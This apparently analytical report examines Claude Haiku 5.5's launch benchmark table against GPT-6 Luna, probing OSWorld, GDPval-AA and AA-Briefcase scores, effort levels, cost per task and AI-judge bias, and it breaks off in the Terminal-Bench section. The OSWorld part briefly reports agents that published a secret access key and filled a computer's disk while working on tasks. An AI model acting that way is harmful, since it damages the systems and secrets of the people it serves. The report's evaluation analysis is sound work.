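# Claude Haiku 5.5 benchmark results against GPT-6 Luna and other small models

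## Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's launch comparison

Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 7 October 2026. GPT-6 Luna, its closest counterpart from OpenAI, came out about two weeks earlier. Each was the cheapest current model in its family that October, and they cost the same except on long prompts. Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 with a table comparing the two models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In the table, Haiku 5.5 scores higher on every benchmark where both models have a score.

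Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their models in tiers. Anthropic's tiers, from lowest to highest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generation had Luna at the bottom, Terra in the middle and Sol at the top, and the GPT-6 generation kept the names Luna and Sol.

### What people use the cheapest models for

The bottom tier exists for easy work that comes in large volumes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) lists summaries, database queries and classification (sorting incoming text into categories), along with live customer support and browser use, where speed matters as much as quality. It also lists compaction, which means condensing the long record of another model's work so that the other model can continue with less text to reread. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, adds form filling, data entry and small edits across many files. For complex coding,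 the company recommends Opus 5.5 instead.

*Claude Haiku 5.5 降本背后*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, collects figures from several early customers' own trials. On AlphaSense's 400 questions about documents, Haiku 5.5 scored 0.84, against 0.76 for Haiku 4.5. HubSpot measured an average of 92.8% over three runs in a simulated customer-records system. Asana found that tasks finished with over 30% less delay than on the model it was already using. The tests and their marking schemes are private, so the results can't be used to rank models against each other, as 雷峰网 also points out. None of the tests includes a score for Luna.

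### Tokens, effort and agents

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and providers charge by the token. Programs called tokenizers split the text, and two tokenizers can produce different token counts for the same page. Haiku 5.5 and Luna both have list prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, though Haiku's price rises once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

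An effort level sets how much a model reasons before it answers. Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with this setting, which has five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max). With Haiku 4.5, a developer who wanted reasoning had to set a token budget for it in advance. Haiku 5.5 adjusts the amount of reasoning to the task, and the effort level raises or lowers the overall amount. Reasoning tokens count as output.

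The programmer and blogger Simon Willison showed this effect with a small test in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). He asked the model at each of the five effort levels to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At low effort, the drawing took 7 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent. At max, with the same prompt and list price, it took 5 minutes and 9 seconds and cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much, because the model produced 67,647 tokens in response to a 27-token prompt.

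This is why testers also report cost per task, the average cost of completing one benchmark task, which depends on the price and on how many tokens the model uses. This cost can vary widely between models. In *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison of two earlier models by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, a task at low effort cost $0.01 on Luna and $0.51 on Sonnet.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. 量子位's *Claude新Haiku发布！暴击GPT-6 Luna，比梁文谷还便宜，OpenAI只能送重置卡挽尊* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives an example. Its writers asked Haiku 5.5 to add the prices of GPT-6 and DeepSeek models to a table on Anthropic's launch page. The model inserted the figures with a script in the browser's console rather than editing the page's elements directly.

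A subagent is an agent that does part of a job for a stronger model. Rogo, which makes AI tools for finance, has Haiku subagents pull revenue figures from 10-K filings (the annual reports US companies submit to the regulator), and a larger model then turns the figures into a presentation. Price matters a lot for subagents because many can run in parallel, while planning ability matters less because the larger model does the planning. A buyer who wants subagents should therefore read a benchmark table differently from one who wants a single model to do everything.

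### Four releases in a year

Anthropic released the earlier Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025 as the cheapest member of the Claude 4.5 family (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). Anthropic's own *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* described the model's coding as similar to that of Sonnet 4, a mid-tier model that the company had considered state of the art five months before.

Anthropic then released no new model in this tier for almost a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 (Artificial Analysis (2026) had results for it on 9 July) and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. GPT-6 Luna was half the price of its predecessor, which left Haiku 4.5 costing ten times as much as its main rival. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 fifteen days later, after Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and matched GPT-6 Luna's price to the cent for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

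Anthropic's comparison sets Haiku 5.5 against GPT-6 Luna, a rival of the same age, and Haiku 4.5, a predecessor that was very old by the standards of the field. Haiku 4.5 is much easier to beat. It scores 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test that Anthropic still cites for it, but 0.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests in the new table. The improvement from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is very large, but it is little help in judging how Haiku 5.5 compares with the other models that people could buy in October 2026, for which Luna's scores are more useful.

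### The launch scores

Anthropic's table compares four models. It includes Sonnet 5.5, which has twenty times the list price of Haiku 5.5, "for reference". The figures below come from Anthropic's announcement, 雷峰网, and *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026), a cloud engineer's comparison. Where a cell is empty, Anthropic may still have published a score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
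|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office work | 1578 | 1336 | 1824 | 614 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Office work | 1620 | 1437 | 1840 | 735 |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | Operating a computer through its screen | 72.4% | | 83.9% | 15.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Multi-step work on a command line | 39.2% | | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| FrontierCode 1.1, main test | Programming | 46.4% | | 52.1% | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions | 45.9% | | | |
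| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 57.4% | | | |

The first two rows show Elo scores and the rest show percentages. An Elo score is a rating computed from pairwise comparisons, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. Only the gap is meaningful, so a score of 1620 can't be compared with 72.4%, and it doesn't indicate twice the quality of a score of 735.

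### Test conditions

The OSWorld row covers the offline subset of that benchmark, and the FrontierCode row covers its main test, so neither result is comparable with another model's score on a different selection of tasks. Benchmarks also change quickly. In July, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Luna 75 points on its index for coding agents, which was based on three tests, including Terminal-Bench v2. That score isn't comparable with Haiku 5.5's 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

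Scores on Terminal-Bench and OSWorld also depend on the agent's harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, so Artificial Analysis names both in its coding index. For example, it lists GPT-5.6 Sol "in Codex", OpenAI's coding tool.

Of the test conditions, effort level leaves the most room for a misleading comparison. Artificial Analysis gives the level for each model it lists, as in its comparison of Claude Sonnet 5 at max effort with GPT-5.6 Luna at max. Anthropic's table labels its columns only with the models' names. Haiku 5.5 runs at medium effort unless the user changes it, and Willison found that reasoning cannot be turned off completely. If a score comes from max effort, a customer who keeps the default is using a different configuration, probably a weaker one and certainly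 a cheaper one. Anthropic did publish charts of score against cost at the various effort levels for OSWorld, GDPval-AA and Humanity's Last Exam. In discussing them, 雷峰网 observes that extra effort does not improve scores equally on every test, so readers cannot estimate a medium-effort score by applying a fixed adjustment to the max-effort one.

The comparison also depends on who tested Luna. A rival's figure in a launch table can come from the rival's own publications, an outside tester, or the company launching the new model. The last kind deserves the most caution, even if the company is honest, because a lab knows how to get the best out of its own model and has less reason to spend weeks tuning prompts and harness for someone else's. The two office-work tests have the clearest outside connection, since Artificial Analysis uses both in its Intelligence Index, a composite score it computes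 from ten benchmarks. The index also includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, which gives readers somewhere to check them. It does not include OSWorld or FrontierCode.

Press coverage mostly left out these details. Willison's post and *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (Gangwar, 2026) both report the result against Luna without giving Luna's effort level or the source of its scores.

### Does Haiku 5.5 win every row?

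Gangwar, of the news site Android Authority, reports that Haiku 5.5 beats Luna on all the benchmarks that Anthropic shared. 量子位 also says it beats Luna on each one. Willison is more careful, writing only that Haiku "reports higher benchmark scores". All three were reading the same table, so their agreement confirms what Anthropic published but adds no further evidence about the models.

Strictly, the claim can cover only the rows in which Luna has a score, because a blank allows no comparison. The lead in the two office-work rows is 183 Elo points on GDPval-AA and 242 on AA-Briefcase. For computer use, programming and expert questions, this report relies on Gangwar's and 量子位's accounts of the table for the clean sweep.

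The clean sweep also includes fewer independent wins than the number of rows suggests. Two rows use the same Humanity's Last Exam questions, and GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase both test office work, so a model that is good at one will tend to be good at the other. Anthropic also chose the tests. Companies rarely lead a launch with a benchmark that a competitor wins, and a different selection might have produced a less one-sided result. Anthropic did include some unflattering evidence, since Haiku 5.5 gets little more than half of Sonnet 5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. That gap doesn't fit well with Gangwar's remark that the small model approaches Sonnet's numbers.

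According to *Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT, the model struggles to match Luna and Chinese competitors on performance for the price. Haiku 5.5 has the same list price as Luna and higher scores in Anthropic's comparison, but that comparison doesn't include costs. A model that reasons at greater length can score higher on every benchmark and still cost more per task, so both judgments can be right.

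## Computer use, tested on OSWorld 2.1

In OSWorld 2.1, a model operates a desktop computer. Anthropic reports a score of 72.4% for Haiku 5.5, which is 23.5 points above GPT-6 Luna (48.9%) and 11.5 points below Sonnet 5.5 (83.9%). It reports 15.7% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also published costs for this test, so readers can work out how much a better result costs.

### How OSWorld works

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, maintains OSWorld. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task in the original version has a written instruction, a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and a checking script. The model receives a screenshot, responds with an action such as clicking or typing, and then receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. The script checks only the machine's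 final state.

The original OSWorld tasks took a person about two minutes each, and the best models now score above 80% on them. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task.

One task begins with the request "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." ExpenseFlow is a mock expenses website. The model has to read a guide to find the right account codes, match receipts in an email inbox to charges in a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. The documents also contain an inconsistency, and the model should ask the user about it before submitting. A second model plays the user.

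Models can write code and edit files directly as well as click. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between code and the screen. A high score therefore shows that a model can do office work on a computer, but not how well it uses a mouse.

### Partial credit and finished tasks

The script makes about 27 checks per task, which yield two scores. The strict score is the percentage of tasks on which a model passes every check, and the partial score is the average share of checks passed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the strict score. In the best run in XLANG Lab's paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but a strict score of only 20.6%.

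Haiku 5.5's 72.4% is almost certainly a partial score, although 量子位 calls it accuracy. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Anthropic's earlier headline figures on OSWorld 2.0 as partial scores. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic's top tier, scored 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict. The cheapest Claude model is very unlikely to have finished 72.4% of the tasks when a model three tiers up had recently finished 41.7%.

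### Versions of the benchmark

XLANG Lab revises OSWorld often. Steel.dev lists two releases of version 2.0, dated 24 June and 8 August 2026, with different tasks and grading. It has no entry for version 2.1, so it doesn't show what changed in that version. Anthropic also modified some tasks and grading when it tested Fable 5.1 on the August release.

This makes it risky to compare Haiku 5.5 with models outside Anthropic's table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for the company's flagship model, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Taken at face value, the two scores would put Anthropic's cheapest model level with OpenAI's best model of September. Haiku 5.5 may be that good at computer use, but easier tasks or more lenient grading in version 2.1 could also explain its score.

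### How solid is the lead over Luna?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents computer use as one of the strengths Luna takes from Astra. Steel.dev lists OSWorld 2.0 scores for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol but not for Luna, so its list can't confirm the 48.9% that Anthropic reports for Luna.

The list does show how much results vary when different organisations test the same model:

| Model | Developer's own partial score | Another tester's partial score |
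|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7% | 54.8% (XLANG Lab) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | 62.7% (Snorkel AI) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | 68.3% (Snorkel AI) |

Snorkel AI is a data company that helped create the benchmark. The largest difference here is 2.3 points, about a tenth of Haiku 5.5's 23.5-point lead over Luna. If Anthropic tested Luna about as competently as these organisations tested each other's models, the choice of tester can't explain that lead.

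Effort level could explain much more of the gap. Haiku 5.5's score rises by 30.4 points from low to max effort, and Anthropic's table doesn't give Luna's setting. If Anthropic ran Luna at less than full effort, the gap between the two models at their best could be much smaller. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 scores 42.0%, which is 6.9 points below Luna's score. At medium effort, its default, Haiku 5.5 could score above or below Luna.

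### What extra effort buys

量子位 reports the two ends of Haiku 5.5's effort curve and a single point for Haiku 4.5. The last column divides cost by score.

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 42.0% | $0.07 | $0.17 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 72.4% | $0.61 | $0.84 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | $1.45 | $9.24 |

Going from low to max effort multiplies Haiku 5.5's cost by 8.7 and its score by 1.7. Even at low effort, it scores 2.7 times as high as Haiku 4.5 for about one-twentieth of the cost. 量子位 describes low effort as half the price of Haiku 4.5, which greatly understates the saving. Half is closer to the cost at max effort, which is 42% of Haiku 4.5's.

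The saving at max effort is smaller than the price cut would suggest. Haiku 5.5's list price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens is a tenth of Haiku 4.5's, so the same amount of text would have cost about $0.15 per task, but the actual cost is four times that. Haiku 5.5 must have used many more tokens, been charged at its higher price for long prompts, or both.

Scores at the medium, high and xhigh settings can't be reliably estimated by drawing a straight line between the lowest and highest settings, because the gains from extra effort can be uneven. In XLANG Lab's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, raising effort from medium to max increased the partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% and the cost of a full run from about $1,550 to about $2,410. But the model finished nine tasks instead of ten (8.3% instead of 9.3%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

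### Cost per successful task

If the scores counted only finished tasks, the last column of the table would be the cost per successful task, $0.17 at low effort and $0.84 at max. The scores probably include partial credit, in which case the true costs are higher and low effort has less of an advantage.

Other models' results give a rough estimate of how many tasks Haiku 5.5 finishes. On Steel.dev's list, an agent from Simular has a partial score of 73.0% and finished 28% of the tasks, while Snorkel AI's run of Opus 5 has 68.3% and finished 31%. Sonnet 4.6, whose partial score of 41.5% is close to Haiku 5.5's at low effort, finished 8%. If Haiku 5.5 follows the same pattern, it finishes about 30% of the tasks at max effort and 8% at low effort, and each finished task costs about $2.00 at max and $0.90 at low. These estimates combine different models and releases, so they could easily be off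 by a third or more.

The comparison that makes low effort look cheaper leaves out the work of finding and fixing failures. At an 8% success rate, a person has to do that work after eleven of every twelve attempts. Max effort costs $0.54 more per attempt and raises the chance of finishing by about 22 percentage points, so it pays for itself if a finished task is worth more than about $2.50. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, so max effort is the better buy for work of that length at almost any wage.

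Another option is to try every task at low effort first and rerun only the failures at max. This saves money if low effort finishes more than 11.5% of the tasks, the ratio of its cost per task ($0.07) to that of max effort ($0.61). If it finishes 8%, the average cost is $0.63 per task, slightly more than using max effort from the start. If it finishes 42%, the average is $0.42. The approach suits short jobs that the model usually gets right. It also needs a cheap way to detect failures and a way to undo the changes they made, since a second attempt at an expense claim shouldn't start from a half-completed form.

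Low effort makes the most sense for simple, repetitive steps that a program can check, such as copying a value from one system to another. It also suits jobs where someone is waiting for the answer.

### Flawed checks and the maintainers' replies

XLANG Lab and collaborators note that checking scripts sometimes mark correct work as wrong, for instance over a harmless formatting difference. Such errors would tend to lower weaker models' scores the most, because those models have more failures. Suppose, for illustration, that the scripts wrongly withheld 15% of the credit that each model missed on OSWorld 2.1. Correcting this would give Luna about 8 more points and Haiku 5.5 about 4. Haiku 5.5's lead would shrink to about 20 points, which is still large.

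XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking the original OSWorld tasks before releasing them in April 2024, but still collected about 300 reports of problems afterwards. It has kept correcting the tasks. Epoch AI considers comparisons over time on the original OSWorld to be of uncertain value because the instructions keep changing.

For version 2.0, the lab built its own copies of 31 websites, so a redesign or a block on automated visitors can't break a test. Two people complete each task by hand before release. The lab also checks whether a scoring script would reject correct answers or accept shortcuts. For example, a script that checks only the stops on a walking route would also accept a driving route.

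A language model grades the checks that need judgment, such as whether an email suits its context. These checks make up 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of any one task's score. Testers don't all use the same grader. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to grade Fable 5.1. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests software for running agents on long tasks, used the same Qwen model as the agent, the simulated user and the grader.

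The harness can also affect scores. When XLANG Lab let Opus 4.8 send several actions at once, its partial score rose from 49.3% to 54.8%. The same change barely changed Opus 4.7's partial score but raised the share of tasks it finished from 13.9% to 18.2%.

Another objection is that checking the final state reveals little about how an agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) points out that an agent that mistypes needs a different remedy from one that misses buttons, though both may be scored simply as failures. It divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and has language models judge each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

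Agents can also do damage while working toward a good result. XLANG Lab therefore added separate safety checks to some tasks in version 2.0. In one case an agent uploaded a software project and published a secret access key with it. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

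## Office work, tested on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase

GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase have AI models compare the documents that two other models produced for the same task. They use this method because a script can check whether an expense claim ended up in the right state, as OSWorld's do, but can't judge the quality of a board presentation. Haiku 5.5 leads Luna by 183 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which means it should win about 74% of such comparisons, and by 242 points on AA-Briefcase, which means it should win about 80%. However, the high score is expensive, since Haiku 5.5 at max effort costs more per GDPval-AA task than Haiku 4.5 did.

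### GDPval-AA: tasks from 44 occupations

The tasks come from OpenAI's GDPval dataset. OpenAI picked nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then collected tasks from 44 of the highest-earning knowledge occupations in those sectors. A task takes an experienced professional seven hours on average. Artificial Analysis uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* includes an example task for an audio technician. A five-member touring band needs a one-page PDF showing venues how to set up the stage. Each member wants something different in their monitor speaker. The bass player also brings an accordion and an acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. The plan has to show all the equipment as icons, list the inputs and outputs side by side at the top, and number the speakers counterclockwise from stage right. There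 is no answer key because two technicians could draw very different plans that both work.

The model works in an isolated Linux computer that already holds any reference files. It can run code, search the web, read web pages and, if it accepts images, look at what it has made. It has up to 250 turns, each consisting of one message and any tool calls in it. It can't ask questions, so it must make reasonable assumptions and note them when it submits its files. It can also give up. Every model runs in the same harness, Stirrup, which removes one of the uncertainties that affect OSWorld scores.

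A judge then receives the task, the reference files and two models' submissions, labelled only A and B in random order, and picks the better one. One of three models judges each comparison: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### AA-Briefcase: projects that last for weeks

Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Briefcase with experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks across four simulated projects, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Each project runs for several weeks and has up to five tasks a week, such as producing a financial model or a board presentation.

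Much of the difficulty is in finding the relevant information. The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict each other. In the June results, the stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that they could answer from the task description alone, but only about 40% of those that required five or more files. Weaker models' pass rates fell more as the number of files grew.

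The model gets up to 500 turns and no internet access. It starts each task without its own earlier work, though some later tasks come with a standard set of earlier results so that poor work in one week doesn't affect the next. Although the project is labelled "multi-week", the test therefore doesn't measure whether a model can keep a project on track for weeks.

Artificial Analysis grades each submission in three ways. It uses a list of pass-or-fail checks to test whether the model followed instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Judges also compare pairs of submissions, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines all three into a final rating, after converting the pass-or-fail results into simulated matches between models.

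### From verdicts to ratings

Artificial Analysis turns thousands of verdicts into ratings by finding the set of ratings that makes the observed wins and losses most probable. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so it fixes one model's rating by hand on each benchmark. It sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at max effort to 1600 on GDPval-AA v2.1, and GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 on AA-Briefcase. Haiku 5.5's ratings of 1620 and 1578 on the two benchmarks are therefore relative to different models, and their similarity is a coincidence.

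The score of 1620 also doesn't show how Haiku 5.5 compares with a human professional. An earlier version of GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, set human performance at 1000, but version 2.1 dropped that reference point.

On the usual Elo scale, this formula converts a gap into an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The win rates below assume that Artificial Analysis follows the convention that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The 183-point gap on GDPval-AA then gives the higher-rated model a win rate of about 74%, calculated as 1/(1 + 10^(−183/400)). A tie counts as half a win.

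| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 | Haiku 5.5's expected win rate | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Haiku 5.5's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1840 | 22% | 1824 | 20% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 1620 | | 1578 | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1437 | 74% | 1336 | 80% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 735 | over 99% | 614 | over 99% |

Haiku 5.5 sits almost halfway between Luna and Sonnet 5.5 on both tests. It should beat Luna about as often as Sonnet beats it.

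One reason not to take these percentages too literally is that Artificial Analysis fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, a statistical model that allows for judges sometimes picking the worse submission. In the standard version, if a judge is right with probability q and the better model deserves to win with probability p, the judge picks the better model with probability qp + (1−q)(1−p). If judges are right 90% of the time, a model that deserves to win 74% of comparisons would win only 69% of the verdicts. The table's figures are estimates of p, so the raw verdicts were probably closer to even.

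Second, after an initial round, Artificial Analysis mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because those matches are the most informative. Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 have therefore probably rarely been compared directly. The 885-point gap between them on GDPval-AA comes mainly from chains of results against models rated between them, and its exact size matters little when one model would win nearly every time. The percentages for AA-Briefcase are even rougher, because its combined rating mixes judges' preferences with simulated matches.

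### How firm is the lead?

Chance can't explain the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Luna on GDPval-AA or AA-Briefcase. The top 15 entries on the GDPval-AA leaderboard have 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±18 to ±27 points. If Haiku 5.5 and Luna each have an interval of ±25 points and their errors are independent, the gap is 183 points, plus or minus about 35, which implies a win rate between 70% and 78%. The intervals in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* are narrower, at around ±10 points, and would put the win rate there between 79% and 81%.

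Memorised answers are a more serious possibility on GDPval-AA, because a developer could train on its public tasks, deliberately or not. But the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase are private, and Haiku 5.5's lead is larger there. OpenAI also created the GDPval tasks, so Anthropic can hardly have designed them to suit its own models.

The scores also suggest who tested Luna and at what effort level, which Anthropic's table doesn't say. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard rates Sonnet 5.5 at 1838 at max effort and 1742 at xhigh, and Anthropic lists 1840. On AA-Briefcase, the leaderboard has 1811 at max and 1736 at xhigh, and Anthropic lists 1824. Anthropic almost certainly used Artificial Analysis's ratings for Sonnet at max effort, since small differences like these are expected as new results come in. If it did the same for Luna, an outside firm tested both models in the same harness,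 probably at their highest settings. That would make these two rows better evidence than the OSWorld row.

However, neither rating measures whether the work is good enough to use, since a model can win a comparison because the other submission was worse. When AA-Briefcase launched in June, the highest-rated model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. Newer models have surely improved on these results, but a buyer should still expect Haiku 5.5's winning documents to contain mistakes.

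### What the high score costs

量子位 reports Haiku 5.5's rating and cost per task on GDPval-AA at the lowest and highest effort levels.

| Model and setting | Elo score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 1125 | $0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 1620 | $0.87 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 735 | $0.24 |

At low effort, Haiku 5.5 should beat Haiku 4.5 about 90% of the time, at about 1/24 of the cost. At max effort it is far better still, but it costs 3.6 times as much as Haiku 4.5, despite the tenfold price cut on shorter prompts. On OSWorld, however, Haiku 5.5 at max effort cost less than half as much as Haiku 4.5.

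The extra cost must come from extra tokens. Haiku 5.5 must have used about 36 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 if every prompt stayed below 100,000 tokens, or about 7 times as many if every prompt was longer than that, where its price is half of Haiku 4.5's. Both figures ignore discounts for cache reads and changes in the mix of input and output. The new tokenizer explains only a little of the increase, since it produces about 30% more tokens for the same text, according to Anthropic's documentation. Most of the increase must come from longer reasoning and more steps.

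For a report that would take a professional seven hours, 87 cents is very little, and the buyer should consider whether to pay for Sonnet 5.5 instead. But for a company that drafts 100,000 short documents a month, 87 cents each adds up to $87,000, compared with about $1,000 at about one cent each.

Work like AA-Briefcase could cost more, because each task involves hundreds of files and an agent that loads many of them at once will pass the 100,000-token threshold. In June, the average cost per task ranged from about $0.04 on DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 on Claude Fable 5.

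### Haiku 5.5 and Luna at equal cost

Haiku 5.5 beats Luna comfortably when both run at what are probably their top settings. Neither Anthropic's table nor 量子位's account of the cost chart gives Luna's cost per task, so we can't compare the two at equal cost, but we can still estimate how cheap Luna would have to be to win that comparison.

Haiku 5.5 at low effort is 312 points behind Luna and would lose about 86% of comparisons with it. At max effort it is 183 points ahead. If each tenfold increase in spending on Haiku 5.5 adds the same number of points (about 255), it draws level with Luna at about $0.17 per task. Because the low-effort cost of $0.01 per task is rounded, this estimate could be anywhere from $0.13 to $0.19. It would be lower if the first few cents of extra reasoning help more than later ones.

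So if Luna scored 1437 at a cost of less than about $0.17 per task, it was the better buy at that level of quality. That seems quite possible, because $0.17 buys 340,000 output tokens at Luna's list price, and Claude Fable 5, one of the heaviest token users on AA-Briefcase, averaged 139,000 per task. Input tokens are also billed, though, and could use up much of the difference. 量子位 notes that Haiku 5.5's average cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests was less attractive than its price, which is consistent with Luna being the cheaper model here.

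Someone who wants better quality than Luna's at this list price has a better reason to choose Haiku 5.5, and may not need max effort to get it. The GDPval-AA leaderboard lists four larger Claude models at both xhigh and max effort, and they score 26 to 96 points higher at max. If the same holds for Haiku 5.5, it would score about 1520 to 1590 at xhigh, still well ahead of Luna.

### Can AI models judge each other's work?

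The language models that judge both tests might favour submissions from their own developer's models. Of the three judges, Claude Opus 5 has the same developer as Haiku 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol has the same developer as Luna.

The first version of GDPval-AA was more exposed to this problem. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge. Artificial Analysis switched to a panel of judges in June 2026. It also hides the models' names and spreads each model's comparisons evenly among the judges. A judge may still recognise a related model's style, but if Claude Opus 5 favours Haiku as much as GPT-5.6 Sol favours Luna, the two biases roughly cancel out.

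Suppose they don't, and only the Claude judge is biased. In the most extreme case, it decides a third of the comparisons between Haiku 5.5 and Luna and picks Haiku every time. For Haiku to win 74% overall, the other two judges would still have to prefer it 61% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 80 points. If Haiku actually won closer to 69% of the verdicts, as in the earlier example of judges who err a tenth of the time, the other two would prefer it only 54% of the time. Bias in one judge could therefore almost erase the lead on GDPval-AA. Bias on that scale is very unlikely, and a more ordinary amount would narrow the gap only modestly.

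There is little direct evidence about self-preference on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis checked for it on a different benchmark, the legal test Harvey LAB-AA, and found minimal bias. The judges there, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, graded pass-or-fail criteria. Choosing the better of two documents, as GDPval-AA requires, leaves more room for taste, so the result is encouraging for GDPval-AA but not conclusive.

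The leaderboards offer some indirect evidence that supplying a judge isn't enough for a company's models to rank high. OpenAI supplies one but has no model among the top 15 entries on either test. Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese lab behind Kimi all have entries there without supplying a judge.

A bias shared by all three judges would be harder to detect, and adding more judges wouldn't remove it. Claude models hold 9 of the top 15 places on GDPval-AA and 10 of the top 15 on AA-Briefcase. Yet on the broader Intelligence Index, from which Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA in October, GPT-6 Astra was only one point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Claude models may be unusually good at producing office documents, or AI judges may tend to overrate Claude's documents, and either could partly explain Haiku 5.5's lead over Luna.

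Claude's documents might deserve to win partly because some Claude models check how their work looks. On AA-Briefcase in June, Claude Fable 5 viewed images of its own work an average of 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 12 times, compared with about 0.1 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A model that looks at its slides before submitting them can fix text that runs off the page. The two Claude models also had the best ratings for presentation.

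The pass-or-fail checks on AA-Briefcase are the best protection against judges being swayed by polished presentation, because they test whether the content is right. Separate scores for correctness, analysis and presentation would show where Haiku 5.5's lead over Luna comes from, but Anthropic's table gives only the combined rating. The checks could still pass a convincing reference to an email that doesn't exist, because the models that grade them see the submission but not the source files it cites, and are told to accept a citation if it is present, specific and well formed.

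## Programming, tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode

Luna comes much closer to Haiku 5.5 in programming than in computer use. On FrontierCode 1.1, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, Haiku 5.5 scores 46.4% and Luna 42.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests longer command-line jobs, Haiku 5.5 scores 39.2%, far below Sonnet 5.5's 70.6% but up from Haiku 4.5's 0.0%.

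### How Terminal-Bench works

In a Terminal-Bench task, an agent gets written instructions and a command line. It reads files, runs commands and deals with errors. When it finishes, automated tests check the result. A typical task is to set up a server so that any web page a user uploads appears on a website. The tests would upload a page and check that it appears on the site, so the agent could use any software that makes this work.

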